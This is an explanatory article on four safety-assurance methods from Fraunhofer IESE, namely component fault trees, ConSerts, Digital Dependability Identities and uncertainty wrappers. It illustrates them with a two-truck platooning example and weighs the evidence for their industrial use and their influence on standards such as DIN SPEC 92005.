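# Fraunhofer IESE's safety methods: use in industry, influence on standards, and criticism

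## The institute and how its four methods work

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE) is a research institute in Kaiserslautern, in south-western Germany. One of its long-running subjects is how a manufacturer can show that a software-controlled vehicle or robot is safe, meaning that it will not hurt people more often than society accepts. The institute developed or helped to develop four methods for this purpose: component fault trees, Conditional Safety Certificates (ConSerts), Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs) and uncertainty wrappers. The earliest method dates from 2003 and the most recent from 2019.

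Fraunhofer IESE belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's society for applied research. Base funding from the federal and state governments covers around 30 per cent of the society's research budget, and its institutes have to earn the rest by winning publicly funded projects and selling research to companies. Getting companies to use its research is therefore part of a Fraunhofer institute's job, unlike a university department's. The need to earn money also gives the institute a commercial interest in presenting its methods as ready for use. For example, it uses its web page *ConSerts* both to explain one of the four methods and to offer companies tools and software libraries.

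### Functional safety and the assurance case

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software functions working correctly. In a truck's brakes, it covers whether the controller applies them in time, but not whether the discs are strong enough. The general standard is IEC 61508, and the car industry has its own version, ISO 26262. Under both, engineers identify a hazard, judge how serious the risk is, and grade the function that protects against it.

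In IEC 61508 the grade is a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation, and SIL 4 less than one per 100 million hours. The grade also determines which development measures apply. ISO 26262 uses letters instead, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest.

These failure rates suit hardware, which breaks at random. Software always produces the same output from the same input and state, so a bug is a systematic fault. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that existing standards therefore set no probability targets for software. The standards rely on a disciplined development process to keep bugs out. This approach fits machine learning badly, because no engineer writes down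 the behaviour and some errors are expected to remain.

An assurance case is a structured argument that a claim about a system is true, together with the evidence and the stated assumptions. The international standard on the subject calls it a "reasoned, auditable artefact". It is usually structured as a tree, with a claim such as "the system is sufficiently safe" at the top, narrower claims below it, and test reports and analyses at the bottom. An assurance case about safety is also called a safety case.

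### Two trucks

Truck platooning is a good running example because all four methods apply to it. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a platoon of two trucks. A human drives the first. The second follows under automatic control, close enough to save fuel in the slipstream but too close for a human driver to react in time. Radar can measure the gap, and a radio link sends the leader's speed to the follower. The hazard is a gap shorter than the safe distance, and Reich and colleagues grade it ASIL D.

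For the safe distance they take a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017:

d = v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + a·ρ)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time, during which it might still be accelerating at rate a. b_F is the weakest braking expected of the follower, and b_L is the hardest braking expected of the leader. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the leader's. A negative result counts as zero.

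Suppose, for illustration, that both trucks drive at 80 km/h, with a = 1 m/s², b_F = 6 m/s² and b_L = 9.81 m/s². The follower then needs a gap of about 24 metres if the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, and about 42 metres if it is one second.

### Component fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together, and an OR gate means that one is enough. The tree becomes unwieldy for a large system. It is also organized by how failures combine instead of how the machine is laid out, so an engineer who replaces one sensor may have to correct the tree in many places.

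In *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees* (2004), Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel proposed dividing a fault tree along component boundaries. Each component gets a small tree with input ports for failures from outside and output ports for failures it passes on. A radar unit might have the input "no supply voltage", the internal event "antenna defect" and the output "no distance reading", with an OR gate between them. Connecting the components' ports produces the fault tree for the whole system. Each component's tree is a logical function from inputs and internal events to outputs, so established fault tree algorithms still work. A manufacturer can store the radar unit's tree in a library and reuse it for the next truck.

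Suppose that the follower carries two radar units, and that each fails on a given journey with probability 0.001 (again an illustrative figure). The truck loses its distance reading only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now let both units draw on one power supply that fails with probability 0.0001. The truck goes blind if the supply fails or if both radars do:

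0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101

That is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before. The supply accounts for 99 per cent of it, so paying for a third radar on the same supply would barely reduce it.

In a component fault tree, the supply is a separate module connected through ports to both radars, so the analysis counts its failure as one event. If an engineer instead wrote a copy of the supply failure into each radar module and treated the two copies as independent, the answer would be roughly 0.0011 squared, or 1.2 in a million, which is too low by a factor of more than 80.

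Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mäckel presented the idea at a workshop in Canberra in 2003. Peter Liggesmeyer later headed Fraunhofer IESE, and the institute's researchers extended the method. The platooning study uses a variant that Rasmus Adler, Daniel Schneider and Kai Höfig published in 2017. In this variant, the modules follow the services that components offer one another, such as providing the follower's speed, instead of the flow of data between them.

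### Conditional Safety Certificates

To complete a fault tree, an engineer must know all the parts. The two trucks may come from different manufacturers and meet for the first time on the motorway, so neither manufacturer can complete the analysis at the factory. Schneider developed a solution in a doctoral thesis at Kaiserslautern, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014). In this approach, called runtime certification, each manufacturer certifies its own truck subject to conditions, and the trucks finish the safety check by testing those conditions when they meet and the actual configuration is known.

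A ConSert has four ingredients. Guarantees state what the system promises. Demands state what it needs from other systems, and runtime evidence is what it can observe for itself. A Boolean tree of AND and OR gates joins them, so that each guarantee is valid exactly when the conditions below it are true. In the example of Reich and colleagues the follower has three levels:

| Follower's guarantee | Conditions |
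|---|---|
| Safe platooning, high quality (short gap) | Radio delay under 300 milliseconds; follower's own speed measurement healthy; leader's reported speed off by at most 2 km/h |
| Safe platooning, medium quality (longer gap) | The same, but leader's reported speed off by at most 4 km/h |
| No safe platooning | None |

The leader also has a certificate. It guarantees the 2 km/h bound only while two different measurements work, one from the wheel sensors of the leader's stability control and one that a model computes from engine speed. If only the second works, the certificate guarantees a bound of 4 km/h.

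Suppose the wheel sensors now fail. The AND gate under the leader's better guarantee turns false, and the leader can offer only the 4 km/h bound. This doesn't meet the follower's demand for 2 km/h, so the follower loses its first guarantee, keeps its second, and drops back. With the illustrative numbers above, the formula gives a gap of about 25 metres if the leader may be 2 km/h slower than it reports, and about 26 metres if it may be 4 km/h slower. The fault therefore adds about a metre to the gap, whereas a system with a single all-or-nothing level would have had to dissolve the platoon. A radio delay above 300 milliseconds is more serious because it invalidates both platooning guarantees. The follower then has to return to an ordinary distance, which is the 42 metres computed earlier if it reacts within a second.

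Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the opening of a practitioners' handbook on ConSerts, divides the check into two stages. When systems first join, software tests whether their certificates are compatible. The guarantee must concern the same type of service as the demand, and its range of values must be at least as strict. A promise of "at most 2 km/h" satisfies a demand for "at most 4 km/h", but not the reverse. After that, a small monitor in each system continuously gathers evidence and evaluates the trees. It takes a majority vote over recent samples so that one stray reading does not change the result. The institute says the generated program is about 150 lines long, plus ten for each element of the certificate, which is short enough for a person to review.

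On the road, the monitor can only choose among variants that engineers foresaw and approved, so it does no safety reasoning in the full sense. The two manufacturers must also mean the same thing by "speed deviation", which is a large precondition for a method meant to let unfamiliar systems cooperate. The handbook leaves it to standards organisations or similar bodies to define such terms for a whole industry.

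### Digital Dependability Identities

The conditions in a ConSert have to come from a proper safety analysis. The parts of that analysis are usually kept separately, with the safety argument in one document, the hazard analysis in another, and the fault trees in a specialist tool. When someone changes the design, it is easy to miss that the argument now relies on an outdated analysis.

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015), in *WAP*, proposed the DDI as a remedy. It is an "analyzable and potentially executable model" of what engineers know about a component's dependability, and it travels with the component along the supply chain. The co-authors included Yiannis Papadopoulos of the University of Hull, Eric Armengaud of the Austrian engineering company AVL and Marc Zeller of Siemens. The University of York joined Hull, AVL and the institute in the later platooning study, which the EU funded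 through the DEIS project.

The core of a DDI is an assurance case. For the platoon, the top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe, and the supporting models are explicitly linked to the argument. One model records the hazard and its ASIL D grade. Another describes the architecture, including which functions sense, compute and brake. The component fault trees show how failures in those functions could make the computed distance too short, and a safety concept names a countermeasure for each failure. The countermeasure may be a pessimistic constant, such as assuming that the leader can brake at 9.81 m/s², or a monitor, such as having the truck measure the radio delay because it varies.

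Different companies do this work in different tools, so the DEIS partners defined a common format, the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel. The metamodel is a schema that specifies what kinds of element a DDI may contain and how they may refer to one another, so that a truck maker's software can read a DDI written by a radar supplier's software.

An engineer derives a ConSert from such a package mostly by leaving things out. In the procedure that Fraunhofer IESE describes, the top claim of a system's assurance case becomes a guarantee. At the bottom of the argument, points that rely on another system providing something become demands, and points that can only be known during operation become runtime evidence. An argument "over all" of several points becomes an AND gate, and one that needs "at least one" of them becomes an OR gate. The engineer leaves out anything the manufacturer settled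 permanently at the factory, because the truck does not need to evaluate it again.

The last design decision is which truck has final responsibility. Reich and colleagues give it to the follower, because only the follower can bring the platoon into a safe state when the radio link is down. The leader only has to report its own speed, which it can measure better than the follower could from behind.

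It is not entirely clear how closely the two methods fit together in software. The 2015 paper presents ConSerts as a first implementation of DDIs, and Reich and colleagues treat them as the part of a DDI that runs in the vehicle. However, the institute notes in its own handbook that ConSerts are not yet completely integrated into the DDI framework.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The methods so far work with yes-or-no conditions, or with failure probabilities that engineers fix in advance. A component that has learned its behaviour from data fits neither. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author from Bosch, shows where such a component could help the platoon. The leader's braking deceleration, b_L, is at most 9.81 m/s² times the friction coefficient of the road. A cautious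 designer assumes the highest possible friction, because the danger arises when the leader stops quickly. If a learned model could estimate that friction under the leader is only 0.8 instead of 1, the illustrative gap of 24 metres would shrink to about 17.5 metres. But if the estimate is too low, the follower will be too close to the leader.

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a way to quantify that risk. Both worked at Fraunhofer IESE, and the German research ministry funded the project. The wrapper is software that surrounds the model without changing it and adds to each output an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong.

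The approach separates three sources of uncertainty, following a classification that Michael Kläs and a colleague published in 2018. Model fit covers the errors the model makes even under good conditions. Input quality covers the additional errors from rain, darkness or a dirty lens. The third source is use outside the intended scope, for instance when a truck whose model was built for German roads crosses into France.

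A decision tree handles the first two. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) explain in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* that developers collect cases in which they know both the conditions and whether the model was right. An algorithm then looks for splits, such as heavy rain or no heavy rain, that separate situations with many errors from situations with few. Each leaf at the end of a branch represents one kind of situation. The main reason for choosing such a tree is that people can read it and object to it. The drawback is that the estimated uncertainty can jump at the boundary between two leaves. In pedestrian detection, for example, a person at 14.9 metres may get a very different estimate from a person at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, but all were harder to interpret and slower to run.

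The developers next take fresh data that represent the intended use and played no part in building the tree, and count the model's errors in each leaf. The raw error rate would be too optimistic, because a leaf may look good by luck. The wrapper therefore reports an upper confidence bound. Take a leaf with 1,000 calibration cases and no errors. If the true error probability is u, the chance of 1,000 correct outputs in a row is (1 − u)^1000. Setting that chance to 1 per cent and solving for u gives the 99 per cent upper bound:

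u = 1 − 0.01^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46 per cent

If the error rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no errors in the 1,000 cases would have been less than 1 per cent. A single error raises the bound to about 0.66 per cent. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) describes the general form, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

The bound depends heavily on the amount of data. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for models that classify blood cells. They used 99 per cent confidence and removed leaves with fewer than 200 cases for one model and fewer than 50 for the others. By the formula above, the lowest possible bound is 2.3 per cent for a leaf with 200 faultless cases and 8.8 per cent for one with 50. A finer tree describes each situation more exactly, but leaves fewer cases for calculating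 each bound.

Scope comes in last. A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability s that the model is outside its intended scope, for example from the satellite position. Nobody can test a model on a representative sample of everything it was not built for, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that outputs out of scope are never correct. The output is then right only if the truck is within scope and the model is right there. With q for the bound from the leaf, the total uncertainty is

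u = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)

Kläs and colleagues use an equivalent equation in their safety argument, where a leaf bound of 0.46 per cent and a scope risk of 0.05 per cent combine to about 0.51 per cent. They add that the scope risk usually cannot come from statistics alone and needs expert judgement. It is therefore less well supported than the leaf bound.

A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives example bounds on the chance of error for a model that recognises German speed-limit signs, at 99.99 per cent confidence. In Germany, the bound is 0.2 per cent in dry weather and 1.7 per cent in rain of 7 millimetres an hour. In New York it is 100 per cent, whatever the weather. To reach 0.2 per cent at that confidence level, a leaf needs about 4,600 cases without an error.

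In the simplest design that Groß and colleagues consider, a supervisor compares the uncertainty with a fixed limit. If the uncertainty is below the limit, the following truck uses the estimated friction of 0.8 and closes the gap to 17.5 metres. If it is above the limit, the supervisor replaces the estimate with the worst-case value, and the gap returns to 24 metres. A second design varies the limit with the situation, since a collision at walking pace does less harm than one at 80 km/h. For this design, Groß and colleagues cite a warning from ISO 26262 that a designer who divides driving into ever finer situations could lower the safety grade of each one without good reason.

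## Are the methods used in industry?

Well-known companies have tried Fraunhofer IESE's methods. Engineers at Siemens and Bosch have analysed real systems with component fault trees (CFTs). General Motors, AVL and Siemens have applied DDIs to a driver-monitoring system, a truck platoon and a train's emergency brake. Regan, Mc Caffery and colleagues report in *Quality Improvement Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems* that every quality characteristic they looked at improved on average once the companies used a DDI. Marc Zeller and Francesco Montrone of Siemens write in *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) that the benefits of CFTs "can be observed in industrial practice".

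A sceptic could question whether these trials were independent. Jan Reich, who works on DDIs at Fraunhofer IESE, co-wrote the DDI evaluation, and the companies' own teams supplied the scores. Kai Höfig, lead author of the Siemens and Bosch comparison, took a doctorate at Kaiserslautern and had already published on CFTs with the institute's researchers. On this view, the companies have helped with research, but nobody has shown that they use the methods to build their products.

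Both views can be right, because "used in industry" can mean a demonstration, a transfer project or routine use. In a demonstration, people try a method on an example or prototype, usually in a publicly funded research project. In a transfer project, the institute applies the method to a company's own component or teaches the company's staff to do so. In routine use, a company applies the method in ordinary product development and no longer needs the institute. CFTs come closest to routine use, although the public evidence does not establish that they have reached it. The evidence for DDIs and ConSerts consists of demonstrations, and uncertainty wrappers have reached at least one transfer project.

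### Component fault trees at Siemens

*Model-based Reliability and Safety* (Höfig, Joanni and colleagues, 2021) compares CFTs with classic fault trees on two real systems, disguised so that nobody could identify the products. The paper first appeared in 2018. Five of its authors worked at Siemens and three at Bosch, and the EU paid for part of the work through the DEIS project.

One system was a display that combines sensor data with GPS data arriving over a duplicated channel. The engineers wanted to know what could cause a total loss of position data, a partial loss, or wrong data. With the classic method they drew a separate tree for each event, although the trees for total and partial loss differed in only one gate. In the CFT, partial loss appears only in the processing component, which combines the two sources of data, so an engineer who changes the channel interface can ignore partial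 loss. The engineers also modelled the duplicated channel once and used the module twice. Höfig and colleagues warn against doing this without checking for common causes of failure, such as the shared power supply in the radar example.

The other system had two channels, each with two control units and two actuators. A cross-link let the control units of one channel steer the actuators of the other, so the system could survive losing channel A's control units together with channel B's actuators. The classic fault tree looked tidy, but it took the team a while to be sure it was correct. The CFT put almost all the difficult logic into one module, the switch, and left the other modules simple.

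These are plausible advantages, and ordinary engineers modelled the display with only some help from specialists. But the team did not measure hours worked or mistakes made. Höfig and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another, and leave empirical results to future work. They also found that authorities still expect classic fault trees. Software can generate one from a CFT, but the generated tree for the cross-link system was hard to understand. A company may therefore save effort during design but lose some of that saving when it has to explain the analysis to an assessor.

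It is harder to establish whether Siemens went on to use CFTs routinely. *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems* (Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig, 2021) describes how four Siemens businesses worked in 2016, when the paper was written. Train engineers copied an existing design and adapted it, then corrected the many affected safety documents by hand. Medical device engineers calculated failure rates in tables that they maintained with copy-and-paste and cell references. Zeller and colleagues recommend CFTs to remedy such problems, so the method was probably not yet standard.

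Siemens kept working on the method. *Model-based Safety Analysis on Capella using Component Fault Trees (CFTs)* (Zeller, 2019) describes how engineers can attach a fault tree module to each component of a design in Capella, an open-source program for modelling systems. The demonstration uses a textbook case from an aviation guidance document, an aircraft wheel brake for which a total loss of braking is allowed on fewer than five in ten million flights. Zeller's slides still present separate safety documents as current practice.

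Siemens also holds a US patent, Hofig and Zeller (2020), *Method and apparatus for a computer-based generation of component fault trees*. It covers a way to build a CFT from a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and what happens as a result. The program creates a module for each component and turns each failure mode into an internal event and each effect into an output failure. A safety expert can then complete the logic. Many standards require both kinds of analysis, so this could save engineers from doing similar work twice and checking the two versions against each other. The patent shows that Siemens thought the idea worth protecting, but companies patent many things they never use.

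The remaining evidence is a 2018 remark by Zeller and Montrone about industrial practice. They give easier maintenance of the safety analysis as an example of the benefits and cite another publication for it. The remark is equally consistent with routine use and with a few trial projects like the two above. None of this evidence documents routine use, which would require naming a product line or saying how many projects rely on CFTs. The lack of documentation is only weak evidence against routine use, since companies have little reason to publish their internal safety procedures.

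More recently, Zeller of Siemens extended the method to machine learning in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* by adding "deficiencies" to the tree. A deficiency combines a weakness in a function with the condition that triggers it, such as a camera model that misses pedestrians in poor light. Zeller tried this on a small rover that brakes for obstacles using ultrasonic sensors and a neural network. The analysis could show which combinations of faults and deficiencies lead to a collision, but Zeller did not yet have a way to assign probabilities to the deficiencies. Siemens planned to apply the technique to obstacle detection for driverless regional trains in the safe.trAIn research project. The project had 16 partners and a €23 million budget, and was due to run from 2022 to 2024.

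### Do engineers make fewer mistakes with them?

In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues, 2013), eighteen people, eleven of them from industry, used both component fault trees (CFTs) and classic fault trees for modelling tasks from aviation. The number of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the methods, but the participants rated CFTs significantly higher for consistency, clarity and ease of maintenance.

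The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. It also could not show much about maintenance, because the advantage of a reusable module should appear when someone changes the design months later. The participants' preference is encouraging but does not show that CFTs make an analysis more accurate. The result is more credible because Jung and colleagues published it as work of Fraunhofer IESE, which had an interest in a result that favoured CFTs more clearly.

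A classroom trial in Magdeburg in 2018 suggests a possible drawback of CFTs. Thirteen computer science students, in three groups, analysed a cruise control system with two redundant radar sensors. One of the two groups using CFTs treated the failure of a single radar as enough to cause a collision, although the other radar should have covered for it. The group using a classic fault tree also made a serious error, so the trial doesn't show which method is better. But the organisers suspected that working on one component at a time makes beginners lose sight of the whole system. This would matter most for common-cause failures and failures that cross component boundaries.

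### Software for component fault trees

Fraunhofer IESE offers CFTs to companies through safeTbox, an add-on for the commercial modelling program Enterprise Architect. safeTbox combines the fault trees with hazard analysis and safety cases. *The History of safeTbox and the safeTbox Team*, published by the institute, traces the add-on to earlier tools, including one from a collaboration with Siemens, and lists a team of two lead developers and four students. That is a small team for software a manufacturer might depend on for decades, but the institute was still releasing new versions in January 2024, when its *safeTbox™ V3.3* (2024) announced compatibility with newer editions of Enterprise Architect.

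Fraunhofer IESE's *safeTbox*, which advertises the institute's tool of that name, names no company that uses it. It offers a free test licence, and its only example under "selected projects" is a research project called CrESt. It also states that engineers do most safety work in programs such as Word and Excel. This is meant as an argument for buying the tool, but it also implies that the institute does not regard model-based safety analysis as normal practice. Sparx Systems' *Safe-TBox*, which presents the add-on to users of Enterprise Architect, names no company either.

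Better evidence of demand comes from vendors and researchers outside the institute. Ansys, an American engineering software company, has built CFTs into its safety analysis program, medini analyze. However, the user manual chapter *Component Fault Trees (CFT)* describes the feature as a beta version of lower quality than the ordinary fault trees, with calculations that are "not yet fully qualified". An earlier edition has the same warning. A manufacturer could hardly rely on such calculations in a safety case without checking them another way. The program can also convert a CFT into a classic fault tree for authorities that do not recognise the newer form, an obstacle Höfig and colleagues also met.

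*Seamless Integration of Component Fault Trees with MathWorks System Composer and Simulink*, by Rhein, De La Camara Cruz and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, connects component fault trees (CFTs) to two programs that engineers use to design and simulate control systems. Buono, Ramich and colleagues at the engineering firm Berner & Mattner built a tool that derives the structure of a CFT from an existing Simulink model. That group included Bernhard Kaiser, who had introduced CFTs in 2003, so the Munich work is better evidence that the idea has spread beyond its inventors. Neither project shows how many companies use the result.

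### Digital Dependability Identities and the DEIS project

The companies' experience with DDIs comes mainly from DEIS, which ran from 2017 to 2019. In *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the EU's research database CORDIS, the partners report 35 peer-reviewed papers and 20 "tangible outcomes", each with a one-page success story. The number of papers is a poor measure of progress on DDIs. Only one of the publications in CORDIS's *Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS* has DDIs in its title, and others deal with subjects as distant as detecting skin in low-resolution images for the driver-monitoring camera.

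The partners also report that exploitation, meaning commercial or other practical use of the results, is "very challenging", both because a DDI is a set of complementary methods and tools, which is harder to sell than a single product, and because the project had combined developing this technology with four separate industrial applications. The EU's reviewers had asked them to organise their outcomes more clearly and deal with exploitation more precisely. The partners decided to give the core technology away and let the companies exploit their own applications more privately, so any later use inside those companies would be difficult to see from outside.

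Regan and colleagues evaluated Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs) on four systems. General Motors supplied equipment that monitors a driver's health and can make the car park itself in an emergency. AVL used a truck platoon, and Siemens used the emergency brake command of the European Train Control System. The Irish company Portable Medical Technology supplied an app that helps cancer doctors make decisions.

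The partners first chose what to measure. Starting from three international quality standards, a group drawn from the project selected 58 of 185 measures in five online meetings, judging how relevant each was to DDIs and how much work it would take. A team inside each company then scored its own system from 0 to 1, without and with a DDI, using the standards' formulas and agreeing on values by expert judgement. The Siemens team, for example, had four members. These are some of the scores for DDIs used during development:

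| Company | Effectiveness, without → with DDI | Efficiency, without → with DDI |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 0.39 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.62 |
| AVL | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.25 → 0.44 |
| Portable Medical Technology | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.53 → 0.82 |
| Siemens | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.05 → 0.95 |

Regan and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of 39 per cent, meaning 39 points on a 100-point scale. More than half of that gain comes from Siemens, whose team wrote that it was "expecting" a significant increase. Without Siemens, the average gain is 22 points. Across all the measures, the average gains during development were 25.2 points for quality in use, 10.9 for the system and its software, and 17.5 for data.

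In the Siemens scores for data, seven of the ten characteristics did not change. Four of these, including completeness and compliance, were already at the maximum because a train control system has to meet its safety standards with or without a DDI. A company in a strictly regulated industry should therefore expect a DDI to save work more than to improve the final evidence. Siemens estimated the saving in work in advance but did not measure it.

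General Motors and AVL also scored DDIs that run in the vehicle. AVL's score for reliability rose from 0.43 to 0.99, which the company attributed to fewer failures and better avoidance of failures, though notifications were slightly slower. Without a DDI, AVL had rated the platoon's effectiveness at 0.50 and its portability at 0 in the development round, but now rated them at 0.83 and 0.90. General Motors gave the same scores for effectiveness and efficiency in both rounds, with and without a DDI. Both patterns are puzzling, and Regan and colleagues do not explain them.

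The scorers knew which result the project team hoped for, and no outside team repeated the work. The figures are best read as experienced engineers' expectations of where a DDI would help. They also show that the format could handle four quite different systems, which is a reasonable achievement for a demonstration.

The partners published the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel as open-source software, and SESAME, a later EU project, extended the work to robotics. SESAME is also a research project, so it widens the range of demonstrations but is not evidence that a company has adopted DDIs for its products.

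### ConSerts in a robot cell

People outside the institute also see a need for runtime certification. In their 2016 description of industrial practice, Zeller and colleagues discuss a car platform that would accept new functions while the car is already on the road. They call renewed safety approval during operation the central future business case for such a platform, and say that existing methods could not provide it.

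Fraunhofer IESE's main worked example for ConSerts comes from a factory. In *A Worked Example*, a robot picks parts out of a bin while a person brings and removes boxes at the same workbench. A fence would make the robot safe but prevent the cooperation. The factory also changes its set-up often, in the extreme case for every product, so a safety analysis of one fixed configuration would soon be out of date. A ConSert could, for instance, let the robot run at full speed only while a scanner guarantees that it will detect an approaching person.

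The scenario came from a robotics group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and was part of the research project FabOS, so it is a demonstration. Fraunhofer IESE has also developed a generator that turns a ConSert into a monitor written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. This brings the method closer to something a manufacturer could install. But neither the robot cell nor the generator is a certified product, and an assessor will have to be willing to accept a certificate that systems evaluate on their own. The DEIS scores for the truck platoon are the nearest thing to a company's measurement of the approach, and they have all the weaknesses described above.

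### Uncertainty wrappers and current projects

Uncertainty wrappers are the newest of the four methods, so their trials have been small. The blood-cell study by Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, done jointly with a sister Fraunhofer institute, showed that the wrapper works outside road traffic and with several kinds of model. It used flow cytometry, which sends cells one by one past a laser and identifies them by the light they scatter. Because the study was a research partnership between two Fraunhofer institutes, it is not evidence of use in industry.

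The institute went further in a transfer project with IAV, a German engineering firm that develops technology for carmakers. A company outside research therefore considered the wrapper worth trying on its own work. The public account does not report any performance figures, such as how often the wrapper raised a justified warning or rejected a correct output, or whether IAV kept using it.

As of late 2026, the institute's vehicle research includes Mod2SDV and AI4SDV, two projects on software-defined vehicles, whose manufacturers can change important functions through updates after the sale. Runtime certification would clearly be useful for such vehicles, because a year after leaving the factory a vehicle may no longer have the configuration that an assessor approved there. Both are still research projects, and they will be evidence of industrial use only if a carmaker uses their results in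 a vehicle it sells.

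## Have the methods shaped standards and other research?

A standard can spread a method far beyond the companies that work with its inventors, because assessors apply the same document to every manufacturer. A published standard that names one of the four methods or reproduces its design is much stronger evidence of influence than a researcher's place on the committee or a similar idea in the text. A researcher can sit on a committee for years without changing the text much, and an idea as common as estimating uncertainty during operation could have come from many sources.

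Uncertainty wrappers pass this test in one German document, DIN SPEC 92005, but it is not a full standard, and a Fraunhofer IESE expert helped lead the group that wrote it. The evidence that the institute's methods influenced the main international documents on AI and functional safety is far weaker. In research, component fault trees (CFTs) have the best-documented following outside the institute.

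### Uncertainty wrappers in DIN SPEC 92005

Germany's national standards institute, DIN, released DIN SPEC 92005 in early 2024. The 46-page document, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers uncertainty quantification in machine learning, which means estimating how likely a model's outputs are to be wrong. It defines terms, surveys methods, gives requirements and recommendations, and works through two examples.

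The initiative came from IABG, a German testing and analysis company, rather than from Fraunhofer IESE, according to *Wie sicher ist sich die künstliche Intelligenz?* by Rafal Kulaga, who works at IABG. Michael Kläs of Fraunhofer IESE, who co-invented the wrapper, was deputy chair of the consortium. In Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* (2024), Kläs praises the result but admits to being "somewhat biased".

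The clause on requirements and recommendations has twelve headings. Several correspond closely to design decisions in the wrapper:

| Heading in DIN SPEC 92005 | Corresponding feature of the wrapper |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | The estimate changes with conditions such as rain |
| Sources | Model fit, input quality and scope count separately |
| Separation of concerns | Separate software makes the estimate, so the model does not have to |
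| Agnosticism | The wrapper can surround any type of model |
| Statistical confidence | The estimate is an upper bound at a stated confidence level |

The vocabulary matches too. The 2019 paper that introduced the wrapper has the phrase "situation-aware uncertainty estimates" in its subtitle. Fraunhofer IESE's announcement of the DIN SPEC also pairs the specification's terminology, classification of sources and overview of approaches with three earlier papers, all of which Kläs wrote or co-wrote. The institute has an interest in drawing these connections, but they are specific enough for a reader to check.

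Other headings, such as calibration and overconfidence, would probably appear in any document on the subject. Kulaga's own survey of methods doesn't mention wrappers. It covers methods such as deep ensembles, in which developers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. That estimate comes from the models themselves, so it fits poorly with a separation between the model and the estimate. Kulaga also mentions conformal prediction, which, like a wrapper, developers can add to a finished model. The headings therefore seem to fit methods that estimate uncertainty from outside the model best, but a wrapper is not the only such method.

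The clearest evidence is in an annex with two worked examples. In one, a drone uses a camera to find its landing pad and combines its uncertain detections over time. Kulaga uses the same situation to explain IABG's work. The other example is traffic sign recognition, which Fraunhofer IESE has long used to demonstrate wrappers. Its solution names the uncertainty wrapper and reproduces the method's central design, with a diagram of the wrapper and the additional information it receives from outside the model, and a decision tree that splits cases by factors a person can understand.

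But the annex is informative, meaning it explains the document without adding requirements, so a company can follow DIN SPEC 92005 without building a wrapper.

A more serious limitation for safety is that DIN SPEC 92005 sets no requirements for the uncertainty criteria needed by assistance systems or safety functions, such as those for detecting people in a hazardous area, according to AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the platooning example, the specification could help a designer estimate the uncertainty of the road-friction model, but it would not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable before the following truck has to return to the longer gap.

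### How much authority a DIN SPEC has

A DIN SPEC is much easier to produce than a full standard. Under the rules that DIN (2024) published that July, three organisations are enough to form a consortium, and they do not have to represent different interests. Each organisation has one vote and a simple majority decides, so two members of a three-member consortium can approve a document over the third's objection. The foreword then names only those who voted in favour. The consortium does not have to publish a draft for comment, although outsiders have four weeks to comment on the initial plan or ask to take part.

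DIN advertises this speed. In *Today's idea. Tomorrow's standard*, it promises "no obligation to reach a consensus" and calls DIN SPECs "effective marketing instruments". But for full standards, DIN requires experts to work towards a common position. The marketing value matters here because Fraunhofer IESE invites companies that want to implement DIN SPEC 92005 to contact its team.

Machine learning changes fast, which is a reasonable argument for producing documents quickly. KAN (2024), Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization, accepts this argument in general but rejects it for safety at work. It argues that documents affecting workers' safety should come from committees that follow the full rules on who takes part and who approves the text. The exclusion in DIN SPEC 92005 is consistent with this position. DIN SPEC 92007, on test datasets for AI, has a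 similar exclusion for systems that could affect workers' health and safety.

The consortium behind a DIN SPEC must also review it within three years, so DIN SPEC 92005 is due for review by early 2027. The consortium can confirm the text unchanged once, but after six years it must revise the document, propose a standard based on it or withdraw it.

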